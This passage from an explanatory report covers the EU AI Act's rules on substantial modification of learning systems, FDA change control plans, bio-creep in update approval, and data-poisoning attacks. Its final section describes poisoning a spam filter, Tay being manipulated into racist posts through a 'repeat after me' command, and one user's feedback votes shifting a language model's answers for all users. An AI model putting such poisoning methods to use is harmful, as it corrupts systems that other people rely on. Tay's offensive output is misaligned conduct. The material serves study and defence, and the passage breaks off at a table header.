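The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which may not cover a model that the provider's employees retrain once a month. The provider can still rely on the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23), which excludes any change foreseen or planned in the initial assessment, whether or not the system makes it automatically. The dispute over which systems "continue to learn" therefore matters less here than for feedback loops under Article 15.

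Neither route lets providers freely change a system's intended purpose. CERRE reads the exception in Article 43(4) as limiting the compliance part of the definition of "substantial modification", not the part about intended purpose.

The *Blue Guide*, the Commission's non-binding guide to EU product law, allows manufacturers to reuse tests and documents in a new assessment for aspects of the product that the modification did not affect. If a person or company other than the original provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, they become the provider of the modified system and take on the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply the necessary information and technical access.

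### A CV-ranking system retrained monthly

CERRE describes a retailer that buys a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. In one variant, the retailer periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. Suppose instead that the vendor retrains it every month and wants to avoid a new assessment each time. The vendor might declare the following limits, with figures invented here because the Act does not prescribe any.

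| Subject | Declared limit |
|---|---|
| Data sources | Applications to this retailer for entry-level shop jobs in the past twelve months, with suitability labels from recruiters who have not seen the system's ranking |
| Permitted model changes | New parameter values from the same training procedure, with the same input fields, type of model and shortlist cut-off |
| Overall accuracy | At least 88% on a reference set of 2,000 applications |
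| Accuracy by group | At least 85% for each sex and age group, with at least 400 applications per group |
| Rollback | If a released version breaches a limit, return within one working day to the last version that met all of them, after checking it on recent applications |

The version that passed the assessment was correct for 90% of all applicants and 89% of those over 50. In March the vendor retrains the model as planned, and the new version scores 89.6% overall and 88% for the over-50s. The retraining is routine because it uses the declared data and procedure and both scores are within the limits, so the vendor can release the new version without another assessment. CERRE says such retraining may slightly shift performance between demographic groups, and the vendor has allowed for this.

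In June the new version scores 91% overall but only 81% for the over-50s, which breaches the group limit. If the vendor discovers this before release, it can discard the version and leave the system on the market unchanged. If it discovers this only after release, it has already put into use a system outside the range it assessed. The change probably affects compliance with the rules on accuracy and bias, so it is probably a substantial modification. The vendor foresaw that breaches could happen and declared a rollback procedure for them, but it never assessed a system with 81% accuracy for older applicants and found it acceptable. CERRE also says that changes from learning must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. Rolling back ends the problem but does not make the June release compliant retroactively.

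The vendor can safely test the June version on stored applications. CERRE warns that sending a random share of live applicants to the new version could count as deploying a modified system. Article 60 separately allows trials of high-risk systems in real-world conditions, with a test plan, registration, official oversight and the informed consent of the people involved.

Next, the retailer offers a new data source, the performance reviews and attendance records of its current staff, so that the model can learn which applicants became good employees. The declared limits do not include these records. An undeclared data source leads to a substantial modification only if it also affects compliance, which this one probably would. Absences can reflect illness or childcare, and the model could learn to mark down people whose applications suggest either. Good scores on the reference set would not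 show that the system still complies, because the vendor assessed its accuracy limits assuming that the training data would stay of the same kind. CERRE uses the same records in its example of a probable substantial modification, although its retailer also adds video analysis and changes the system's purpose.

Finally, the retailer starts using the rankings to decide which employees to promote. This changes the system's intended purpose, so the system needs a new assessment however accurate it is. If the retailer makes the change on its own, it becomes the provider. CERRE considers a move from one use listed in Annex III to another substantial, but finds an expansion within a single listed use harder to classify, such as when a retailer extends the system from entry-level jobs to all its vacancies. The vendor could prevent this uncertainty by specifying which jobs the system covers and telling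 the retailer not to use it for others.

Some changes affect neither the training data nor the code. CERRE describes a personnel department that adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings menu. Different people then reach the shortlist, so the risks may change too. To allow such adjustments, a vendor could declare a permitted range for each setting and test the system across those ranges. CERRE also considers a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one. The limits in the table would not cover that replacement, since they allow only new parameter values for the same type of model.

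CERRE calls the scope of the initial assessment a strategic choice for the provider. Wider limits on later changes require more evidence at the start but mean fewer new assessments, which gives providers a reason to set the limits too wide. According to Ferrario, systems with the uses listed in Annex III undergo either an internal check by the provider or an assessment by an independent body. Recruitment systems undergo the internal check, so the company that benefits from wide limits also judges whether they are safe.

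### Whether unpredictable drift can be "foreseen"

When the vendor declared its limits, it knew that it would retrain the model in March and how far accuracy could fall, but not what the new parameters would be or which applicants would move up or down the ranking. For every system that keeps learning, the central question is whether such partial knowledge means the vendor "foresaw" the new version.

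The exception for pre-determined changes only makes sense if a provider can pre-determine a range of changes. A strict reading, which requires the provider to know in advance what each change will be, fits the ordinary meaning of "pre-determined" but would leave the exception with almost nothing to cover. A provider that could already specify next year's parameters could install them today and would have no need for the system to keep learning.

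The strict reading does point to a real weakness, however, because limits apply only to what is measured. Suppose the March retraining taught the model to mark down career gaps. Accuracy by sex and age might stay within the limits while people returning to work after caring for a relative received lower scores. Nobody would have assessed that effect, and it is hard to say the vendor foresaw it just because the measured accuracy stayed within the limits.

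CERRE accepts the range approach. It says changes from online learning can avoid a new assessment if the provider anticipated and assessed them and they stay within the limits of the risk assessment. It also urges the Commission not to define substantial modification so broadly that providers hesitate to improve their systems. The report's author takes sole responsibility for its content, but the series it belongs to received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which could benefit from lenient rules. The argument from the purpose of the exception holds despite that interest.

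Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, put more weight on whether the provider can detect a change. They see no substantial modification when an agent chooses tools from a documented list or looks up information in a database, as long as the provider foresaw, tested and documented this behaviour. Updating a model's weights from deployment data may count as one if the provider did not foresee and test it. They consider emergent drift the hardest case, in which an agent finds new ways to combine its tools or gradually changes its behaviour through a memory that persists between sessions.

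A provider that cannot trace such an agent's drift cannot tell whether the agent is still within the range the provider assessed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They wrote in April 2026 and described those requirements as already binding, but the duties for high-risk systems now apply only from December 2027. Their reasoning will still matter then, because a declared limit is of little use if the provider cannot tell when the system crosses it.

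Nannini and colleagues also explain why older product law is of limited help. The *Blue Guide* treats a product as new after a software update if three conditions are met: the update changes the product's original functions, type or performance in a way the initial risk assessment did not anticipate; the hazard has changed or the risk has increased; and someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service. They argue that these conditions suit separate updates, such as new device firmware, but not an agent whose behaviour shifts a little every day without a new release. The AI Act partly avoids this difficulty, because Article 3(23) does not require anyone to supply the system again after the change.

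Ferrario approaches the question through the philosophy of identity, asking when a changed object is still the same object. His example is a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of a respiratory disease mainly affects older people, so the patients no longer resemble those in the training data. For about a month, the provider retrains the model overnight on new hospital data. It also adds constraints to reduce unequal treatment by age, and explanations of what changes would have given a patient a different priority. The hospital's engineers also make changes without the provider's oversight. Clinicians then notice that the explanations for different patients have become uninformative. The provider insists that the system is the same and that its accuracy is stable, while many clinicians want a full reassessment.

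Ferrario argues that an AI system remains the same only if its function, the requirements that define its proper functioning (its "trustworthiness profile"), and the degree to which it meets them (its "trustworthiness level") all stay constant. The new fairness constraints and explanations change the profile, and he thinks the retraining probably reflects a fall in the level. The system is therefore no longer the same unless the provider pre-determined these changes and the overall level stays constant despite the loss of accuracy.

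Ferrario's example is unclear about the effect of retraining, because several other changes happen in the same month. He also describes accuracy as stable when he introduces the case but refers to a drop when he analyses it. If the provider had only retrained the model, declared this in advance and kept every requirement at its assessed level, the system would apparently still count as the same under his account. The case does show that an accuracy figure can stay stable while something else changes seriously, here the explanations that doctors use when talking to families.

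Ferrario considers it impractical to expect providers to anticipate and analyse every permissible change. This is a good objection to demanding a complete list of changes, but a weaker one to declaring a range. The CV vendor could rerun its monthly procedure on three years of past applications, producing 36 successive versions, and check how far each departed from the limits. This would provide the kind of evidence about the procedure that Alpers and Westphal's framework calls for, although next year may bring changes that the past data don't contain.

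The range reading therefore seems better, but only for the aspects of behaviour that the provider specified, tested and can monitor. A provider that declares only an overall accuracy figure has foreseen very little about how the system may behave.

### Many small changes

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as "a change", in the singular, and has no rule for a series of changes. A provider could argue that regulators must judge each update separately. But the definition also refers to the initial conformity assessment, which suggests that regulators should compare the updated system with the one originally assessed. On that reading, twelve monthly updates could together amount to a substantial modification even if none did alone.

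Suppose the CV system's accuracy for applicants over 50 starts at 89% and falls by 0.4 points every month. If the vendor required only that each version be no more than one point worse than the last, every version would pass, and accuracy would reach 84.2% after a year. The fixed floor of 85% would stop the decline in the eleventh month, when accuracy reaches 84.6%.

An accuracy floor limits the total loss of accuracy, but not how many individual outcomes can change. For example, each monthly version might reverse the outcome for 1% of the applications in the reference set, correcting as many errors as it introduces, so accuracy would stay at 90%. If every reversal affected a different application, 12% of the outcomes would differ from those of the assessed version after a year. A vendor could also declare a limit on this difference. If the system approached that limit, the vendor could investigate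 which applicants had gained and lost.

Nannini and colleagues propose comparing the system with the assessed baseline throughout its use. For an agent, the provider would save versions of its tool list, memory and operating rules at set intervals. It would monitor the agent's behaviour, begin a reassessment when drift passed a threshold, and follow a written procedure for deciding whether the change met the definition in Article 3(23). With the saved versions, the provider can reconstruct what the agent could do at a given time. Without them, it may be unable to distinguish real drift from ordinary variation in the agent's answers.

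CERRE suggests periodically reviewing whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial modification. It presents this as a possible safeguard against treating individual updates too leniently, to be weighed against the extra work for providers. Reviews at fixed dates would catch slow changes that no automatic threshold covers, but a harmful change could go unnoticed until the next review.

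Ferrario proposes combining measures such as accuracy, safety and fairness into an overall trustworthiness level with a few broad steps, which he calls plateaus. Small fluctuations within a plateau would have no legal effect, but a fall to a lower plateau would prompt the provider to consider a new assessment. He argues that judging every measure separately would trigger too many alarms, and that a temporary decline in one can be tolerable if the others stay high.

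A combined score can hide the same harm as an average. Suppose the score gives a weight of 0.7 to overall accuracy and 0.3 to accuracy for the worst-served group. A system with 90% overall accuracy and 88% accuracy for that group gets 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 88 = 89.4. If overall accuracy rises to 93% while the group's accuracy falls to 81%, the score is 0.7 × 93 + 0.3 × 81, which is also 89.4. Ferrario's method does not require a weighted sum, and a provider could set the boundaries of each plateau so that no group's accuracy may fall below a minimum. He leaves the choice of measures and weights to the context but wants providers to disclose and justify it, so regulators could at least see whether such a minimum existed.

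Small changes can also add up across systems. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system estimates the risks of surgery and passes its score to two others. One advises on anaesthetic doses, and the other watches for deterioration on the ward, with looser alarm thresholds for low-risk patients. The risk system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, which improves the estimates for elderly patients. Taken alone, the update is probably not a substantial modification. But a given score now describes a different mix of patients, and the other two systems may receive inputs outside the range their providers tested. The ward system could perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The Act does not make clear which of the providers, if any, would need a new assessment.

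A related difficulty arises when several customers use copies of one system. Ferrario points out that the Act has no criterion for deciding whether two standalone high-risk systems in use at the same time count as the same system. If each copy learns from its own customer's data, the copies will gradually diverge. Test results from one copy would then become less and less reliable as evidence about the others, and the provider would have to check each copy against the declared limits.

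### The Commission's guidelines

The AI Act requires the European Commission to develop guidelines on how to apply the provisions on substantial modification (European Commission, *Article 96*, text as amended in July 2026). In June 2026 CERRE described these guidelines as forthcoming. The draft guidelines that the Commission published in May deal only with which systems are high-risk, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). Even those were not final by 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). There is no sign that the Commission had published guidelines on substantial modification by then.

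CERRE wants the guidelines to include criteria for when a change affects compliance and examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial. It recommends existing EU guidance on software changes in medical devices as a model because that guidance combines such examples with a decision flowchart. Numerical thresholds could make the rule more predictable, though CERRE cautions that they should not favour particular technologies. An example covering periodic retraining that slightly shifts accuracy between groups would be especially useful, since CERRE raises that case without settling it.

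## Medical devices in the United States: approving future changes in advance

The United States already has the kind of detailed guidance the EU still lacks, but only for medical devices. A manufacturer asking the FDA to authorise a device can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes how it intends to change the software later and test each change. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This is similar to the EU's pre-determined changes, except that the FDA reviews every plan, while many EU providers assess their own.

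Such a plan depends on the quality of its tests. Statisticians have shown that each update in a long series can pass a sensible-looking test while the device slowly gets worse, a problem known as bio-creep. Manufacturers can limit it by controlling errors across the whole series, but this delays useful updates and uses up a lot of labelled data.

### Section 515C

Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, allows the FDA to approve changes to a device in advance. Many devices reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The manufacturer must normally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A stricter procedure, premarket approval, normally requires a supplementary application for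 any change that affects either. Section 515C removes both requirements for changes consistent with a plan the FDA has already authorised. The FDA said in a webinar that the section applies to all devices, with or without AI.

The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA can also set labelling and performance requirements, and require notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

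Section 515C guards against gradual decline from one product to the next. If a predicate has a plan, a manufacturer must compare its new device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under that plan, and cannot use a version that has since deteriorated as the baseline. But once the FDA has cleared a modified version in a later application, that version can also serve as a predicate.

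The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in December 2024, explains how to write such a plan for a device with AI. The current edition, from August 2025, keeps the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the new edition also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new application. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

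### The three parts of a plan

The FDA illustrates its advice with hypothetical devices. One monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when their heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels suggest they are becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms without missing many more emergencies.

The first part of the plan, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance it should achieve. For the monitor, the false alarm rate must fall significantly, while sensitivity (the share of emergencies it catches) must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. The FDA recommends that the plan contain only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These may add sources of input, such as other smartphone cameras for software that analyses skin lesions, or improve performance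 for a particular group of patients.

The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The manufacturer fixes the acceptance criteria in advance and keeps the test data away from the people who develop the model. If a new version fails, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the version. It may test again only if an investigation shows that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. Retesting makes sense if, say, a corrupted file spoiled the test, but every repeat also gives a useless update another chance to pass by luck.

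In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits of each change against its risks, including unintended bias. It also has to consider how the changes affect one another and what happens when it makes all of them.

If the retrained monitor meets its criteria, the manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users and documents the change. If the retraining also enables the monitor to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer cannot add that claim under the plan, because the plan contains no tests for it. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but has to establish the correct answers by a different method from the one it declared. The manufacturer needs a new application even though the plan covered the change itself. The FDA generally considers a device "adulterated and misbranded" if the manufacturer deviates from the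 plan, and it can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction.

### Automatic updates, local versions and rollback

Manufacturers must state whether software will make a change automatically or people will review it first. In the 2024 guidance, the FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates but regards them as more complex. It suggests setting boundaries on what such updates may change, and discussing them with the agency before applying. None of the six hypothetical devices in the guidance updates itself. According to Healthcare Dive, the AI devices on the US market in December 2024 were all locked.

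A plan can also allow different versions for different hospitals or patients. The manufacturer has to explain which local conditions justify a change, and the labelling should describe the version each user has. For example, the manufacturer of the ventilator software retrains it for patients with a particular condition and releases the new version only at the sites concerned. Local versions are hard to test because results from one hospital may not hold at another, and a single hospital may have too few patients to estimate performance precisely.

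The FDA asks for test data that represent the intended patients by characteristics such as race, sex, age and disease severity. It also asks which high-risk groups need separate evaluation and how the manufacturer will detect changes in those groups' results after release. It sets no maximum gap in results between groups, so their protection depends on the limits in each plan.

The guidance has little on rollback. An appendix includes a question about whether there will be criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version, "if applicable". A device that updated itself every night would need a much firmer plan, since a bad version could reach patients before anyone had examined it.

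*Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) criticises the FDA's guidance for not specifying how to quantify safety over time. It proposes continuously tracking calibration error and the average harm in the worst 5% of cases. In a simulated year of use, a model's AUC stays at about 0.83 while its calibration error rises from 0.02 to 0.12, and the proposed measures would flag the model by the sixth month. Chakraborty constructed this example, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen, but EuroSCORE followed a similar pattern in real hospitals.

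### Devices on the market and changes in 2026

By July 2025 the FDA's public database listed over 1,250 AI-enabled devices, up from 950 in August 2024, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025). These figures do not show how many of the devices have a change control plan. The FDA recommends that the public summary for each device with a plan describe the planned changes and the tests they must pass, which would let a hospital check the plan before buying.

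Manufacturers must carry out planned changes under their quality system, the set of procedures they use to design, produce and document a device. An FDA amendment that took effect on 2 February 2026 replaced most of the agency's own quality system requirements with the international standard ISO 13485. The FDA considers the two sets substantially similar, so the amendment should not greatly change how manufacturers carry out their plans.

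The FDA has also been working on guidance for plans that cover any type of device. It published a draft in August 2024 and put the final version on its priority list, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. MedTech Dive reports that this was one of four final guidance documents with that priority. In May 2026, the FDA's website still had only the draft.

### Cybersecurity under section 524B

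Section 524B of the same Act applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattacks. The manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for disclosing them. It must maintain processes that keep the device secure, and provide updates and patches. It must supply a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and other ready-made components in the device.

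Like the similar duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, these duties do little to stop data poisoning by ordinary users. The FDA addresses the problem more directly in its guidance on change control plans, where it asks what controls will stop someone from maliciously adding or deleting training or test data to impair the model or introduce bias.

### How updates can pass every test while performance falls

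A manufacturer that tests enough useless updates will eventually approve one by chance. At the usual 5% significance level, each useless update has a one-in-twenty chance of passing. If the manufacturer tests twenty of them independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The manufacturer could reduce that figure to about 5% by testing each update at the 0.25% level. But it would then need slightly more than twice as many test cases to keep an 80% chance of recognising a real improvement of a given size.

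Performance can also fall over a series of updates even when every test gives the right answer. Manufacturers often have to show only that a new version is not much worse than the previous one, which is reasonable if the new version is, for example, faster or cheaper. If the permitted loss is one percentage point of accuracy and each of ten updates loses 0.8 points, every update correctly passes, given enough data to measure such small differences, but accuracy falls from 90% to 82%. Comparing each update with the original version would reveal the loss at the second update, which is already 1.6 points below the original.

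*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies both problems. The term "bio-creep" comes from drug trials, where approved treatments can gradually get worse if each new drug has to be only about as good as the last. Feng and colleagues consider the risk greater for software, because companies can change it quickly and easily. They also note that companies have sometimes changed products for commercial reasons, such as making comparison harder for competitors.

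They call an update acceptable if no performance measure falls by more than a set margin and at least one measure improves:

m_k(f′) ≥ m_k(f) − ε_k for every k, and m_k(f′) > m_k(f) for at least one k

Here f is the current version, f′ is the proposed one, m_k is a measure such as sensitivity, and ε_k is the margin for that measure. One real device they discuss, ContaCT, looks for signs of a blocked artery in brain scans and alerts a specialist. It had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%, meaning it correctly passed over 89% of scans without a blockage. The table shows three invented updates to such a device, with a margin of five percentage points for both measures.

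| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable compared with the previous version? | Acceptable compared with the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 89% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 83% | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Update 2 | 84% | 86% | Yes | No |
| Update 3 | 80% | 87% | Yes | No |

Each update lowers one measure by four points and raises the other by one. After three updates, the device is worse than the original on both measures and misses 20% of blockages, up from 13%.

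Comparison with the original would have stopped the second update, but it is not always enough. Suppose a device starts at 80% accuracy, improves to 90% and then loses 0.8 points in each of ten updates, ending at 82%. Each of these ten updates passes both comparisons because it is within one point of the previous version and better than the original, even though together they remove 8 of the 10 points patients had gained.

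The FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original and with the last modified version. An appendix refers more broadly to "previously validated versions, including the original version", which could include the best version so far. A manufacturer would be wise to name the best version in its protocol.

### Approval policies in simulation

Feng and colleagues tested six approval policies in simulations, running each simulation 50 times. They measured sensitivity and specificity and allowed a margin of five points on each. Three of the policies do not control errors across the series of proposals. One approves everything, and the other two test each proposal at the 5% level, one against the original version and the other against the latest approved version. Two more policies, aACP-BAC and aACP-BABR, control errors across the series. The sixth never updates the device.

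In the first simulation, the manufacturer submits up to 200 proposals, each 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. In the second, the proposals improve for 15 rounds, then alternate between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. In the third, the manufacturer retrains a simple model on a growing body of data, so the proposals tend to improve. The table gives sensitivity for each policy, and specificity follows the same pattern.

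| Policy | Gradual decline, final version | Rise and fall, final version | Growing data, average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | – | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with the latest | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| aACP-BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| aACP-BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

Comparing updates only with the latest version led to bio-creep in the first simulation. The manufacturer released about nine updates, and both sensitivity and specificity fell by around seven points. Feng and colleagues left the policy of approving everything out of that simulation because it ends with a useless model. Comparing only with the original version worked well in the first simulation but badly in the second, where it approved about 42 updates. Once the device had improved, versions much worse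 than the current one could still beat the original. The two policies that control errors across the series of updates did well in both simulations.

The first simulation was built to provoke bio-creep, so its results do not show how common the problem is in practice. Feng and colleagues considered the second simulation more realistic, because a manufacturer is unlikely to propose only bad changes. In the second, however, comparison with the latest version gave the best result, by a small margin. A manufacturer cannot know in advance which pattern its updates will follow, which is the main reason to choose a policy that copes with both.

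### How to control errors across the series

Under aACP-BAC, the manufacturer compares each proposal with every approved version, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failed comparison. A harmful proposal can therefore get through only if it wrongly passes at least one comparison. This procedure would have caught both the ten small losses and the decline from 90% to 82%.

The policy also limits the role of luck by giving the manufacturer an error budget. Each proposal t receives an allowance α_t, which is the highest permitted chance of approving it wrongly. Over a moving window, which Feng and colleagues set at 15 time points, the allowances may not add up to more than 0.2:

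expected number of bad approvals in the window ≤ Σ α_t ≤ 0.2

If the manufacturer spreads the budget evenly over 15 proposals, each gets about 1.3%. If it instead tests each proposal separately at the 5% level, 15 bad proposals would produce up to 0.75 bad approvals on average, almost four times the limit.

A proposal that does not pass at first can stay under review while more data arrive. All tests during that period share one allowance, so repeated testing does not give the proposal extra chances to pass by luck. The FDA's exception for repeat tests would be safer with the same rule. When a proposal's test period drops out of the window, the manufacturer gets that proposal's allowance back.

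aACP-BABR is more generous to manufacturers whose devices really improve. When a version proves better than the previous benchmark on every measure, it becomes the new benchmark and the error budget grows. With a base of 0.2 and two new benchmarks in the window, the budget is 0.2 × (1 + 2) = 0.6. A manufacturer cannot earn a larger budget by switching back and forth between two equally good versions, because neither would prove better than the other.

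The mathematical guarantees assume that the patient population and the source of the data stay the same. If these change but the better version stays better, Feng and colleagues recommend adapted tests that combine results from different periods. They also simulated a harder case, in which the ranking of versions keeps changing. In that simulation, aACP-BAC approved harmful updates that looked good for a while, and the device ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for the version that was never updated. Because performance rose and fell in cycles, the averages over the whole period were closer, at 69% and 71%.

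This is a serious limitation, since drift is one of the main reasons to update a device. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies approval policies that control errors while the data change. Until such a method is in place, Feng and colleagues advise manufacturers to check that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before relying on aACP-BAC or aACP-BABR.

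### What strict control costs

Strict control makes patients wait longer for better versions. In the simulation with growing data, every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of at least 95%, but average sensitivity over the whole period was 82.5% under the two strict policies and 92.2% when the manufacturer released every update. The device therefore missed more cases of disease under the strict policies. Their average sensitivity was only 1.5 points lower than under the policy of testing each update against the latest version.

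In another simulation, every proposal was four points better than the current version on both measures, so a stricter policy could only do harm by rejecting or delaying improvements. Average sensitivity was 75.3% under aACP-BAC, 75.7% under aACP-BABR and 77.1% under a policy that compared each proposal with the latest version. Feng and colleagues argue that their policies greatly reduce bio-creep without losing many useful updates. Their figures support this claim when the alternative is another testing policy.

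They also note that improvements too small to detect individually can still reach the device once they accumulate. A test may miss a gain of half a point, but if the manufacturer keeps improving the model, a later proposal will be two or three points better than the approved version, which is easier to detect. Waiting for gains to accumulate helps less when a single update fixes a dangerous fault, so a plan should have a separate, faster procedure for such fixes.

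The other drawback is the need for labelled data. The error guarantees require tests on data collected after the manufacturer has proposed the update. In the simulation of gradual decline, 200 new cases arrived in the first round and each later round brought ten more than the one before, for a total of 239,000 cases over 200 rounds. Every case needs a correct answer to test against, and for some devices establishing it takes years. Feng and colleagues mention a blood test for cancer that its developer checks against diagnoses made within 30 months. A manufacturer that updated such a test monthly could propose 30 versions before it had complete answers for the first patients.

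A reference set gives less reliable results the more it is reused, although using the same set for every update would be cheaper. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on the same 2,000 cases. If the versions make their errors independently, the best score will average about 91.3%, and the developer may mistake this for an improvement. The effect is smaller when versions share many errors, as versions of one model usually do, but it grows if developers study the scores and design the next version to do well on the same cases.

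The FDA asks manufacturers that reuse test data how they will prevent their developers from learning too much about the data. A separate team can run the tests and tell the developers only whether a version passed. A manufacturer can also regularly replace part of the test set, which keeps the data similar to that of current patients. It must then run the earlier versions on the new cases, because scores from different test sets are not directly comparable, and so it has to keep every approved version in working order.

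Even with enough data, strict control cannot continue indefinitely. If the window never ended, the manufacturer would eventually use up its error budget and could approve no more changes. With a limited window the budget recovers, but the number of bad approvals can still grow over many years. Feng and colleagues suggest a thorough expert review every couple of years, with manufacturers using automatic approval policies in between. The FDA's 2024 guidance sets no expiry date for a plan, so a manufacturer that wanted such reviews would have to write them into its own protocol.

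## Attacks through training data: a spam filter, Tay and chat models

The tests that keep a medical device from getting worse over many updates assume that nobody is corrupting the data on purpose. Continual learning makes this assumption riskier, because anyone who can supply data or feedback can influence later versions. An attacker with an ordinary account can also query each new version to see whether the last attack worked, then adjust the next attack.

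Checking new data before the system learns from it would help, but online learning often leaves no opportunity to do so. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of poisoning in networks of connected devices, cites a survey that found that systems learning from live data streams are particularly vulnerable because nobody validates the data offline first.

The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to guard against data poisoning. Poisoning can make a system useless for everyone, or it can cause only a few errors chosen by the attacker, which are harder to notice because average accuracy barely changes.

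### Ordinary words as signs of spam

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes learns from messages already labelled as spam or legitimate, and gives each word w a score:

score(w) = (S_w / S) / (S_w / S + L_w / L)

S is the number of spam messages in the training mail, and S_w is the number of those that contain the word. L and L_w are the same counts for legitimate mail. A word equally common in spam and legitimate mail scores 0.5, and a word found only in spam scores 1. The filter makes a small correction for rare words, then combines up to 150 of the most informative scores into one score for the whole message. By default, it treats the message as legitimate if that score is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

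Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organisation runs one filter for all its staff and retrains it regularly on the mail they receive. The attacker can only send messages, and the organisation labels all of them as spam. The messages contain tens of thousands of ordinary words. The labels are correct, but the filter learns to associate those words with spam and misfiles legitimate mail.

In a test with 10,000 training messages, 101 attack messages (1% of the total) made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would gain nothing from keeping such a filter. Users who switch it off receive all the spam.

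When the attack messages made up only 2% of the training mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages together. A limit on message length would have stopped this version of the attack, but Nelson and colleagues expected that attackers could adapt to such checks.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a narrower attack that hides one particular message from its recipient. For example, a company bidding for a contract might want a rival's offer to be marked as spam. When the attacker could guess 30% of the words in the target message, 300 attack messages changed how the filter classified 60% of the 20 targets. They describe 300 messages as 16% of the training mail, but 300 is 6% of their 5,000-message inbox, so the share of mail an attacker needs is uncertain.

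### What Tay learned and what it repeated

Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within 24 hours Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The next day a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On 25 March Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised in a blog post, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. On 30 March Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Tay posted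 about drugs, and Microsoft shut it down again.

The evidence is mixed for Tay's reputation as a chatbot that users taught to be racist. Some of its posts were repetition. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) reports that when a user wrote "repeat after me", Tay would post whatever followed, which a program could do without learning anything. Lee wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" for this specific attack.

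eWeek also reports that Tay went on to generate offensive posts of its own. Tay may have learned them from users' messages. But a model with fixed weights can also reply to hostile messages in kind, or produce offensive language from its original training data. The promise on the website does not settle the matter, because it went on to mention a more personalised experience, which a chatbot can provide by storing notes about each user. Only a comparison of Tay's model before and after those conversations could show what it had learned.

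The repair depends on the cause. Microsoft could have ended the repetition by removing the command or filtering Tay's posts. If the model itself had learned from the abuse, Microsoft would also have had to delete those messages from the training data and restore an earlier version.

### One user's votes in "LLM Hypnosis"

Many chat services let users rate answers, and some developers train later versions of their models on the ratings. Even sincere ratings can make a model worse, but in *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied whether one user with no special access could deliberately abuse ratings to change what a language model tells everyone else.

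The attacker in their study cannot write the answers used for training, because the model produces all of them. But the attacker can choose prompts that sometimes lead the model to give a false answer, and then vote for that answer. Training on these votes makes the model more likely to give the false answer, including to people who never use the attacker's prompts.

Hillel and colleagues simulated this with Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and checked the results with another. They trained it on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from the attacker. The training method, KTO, makes answers that users liked more probable and answers they disliked less probable. The table shows how often the trained model gave the attacker's answer.

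| Attacker's aim | Choice between two answers, before | Choice between two answers, after | Open question, after |
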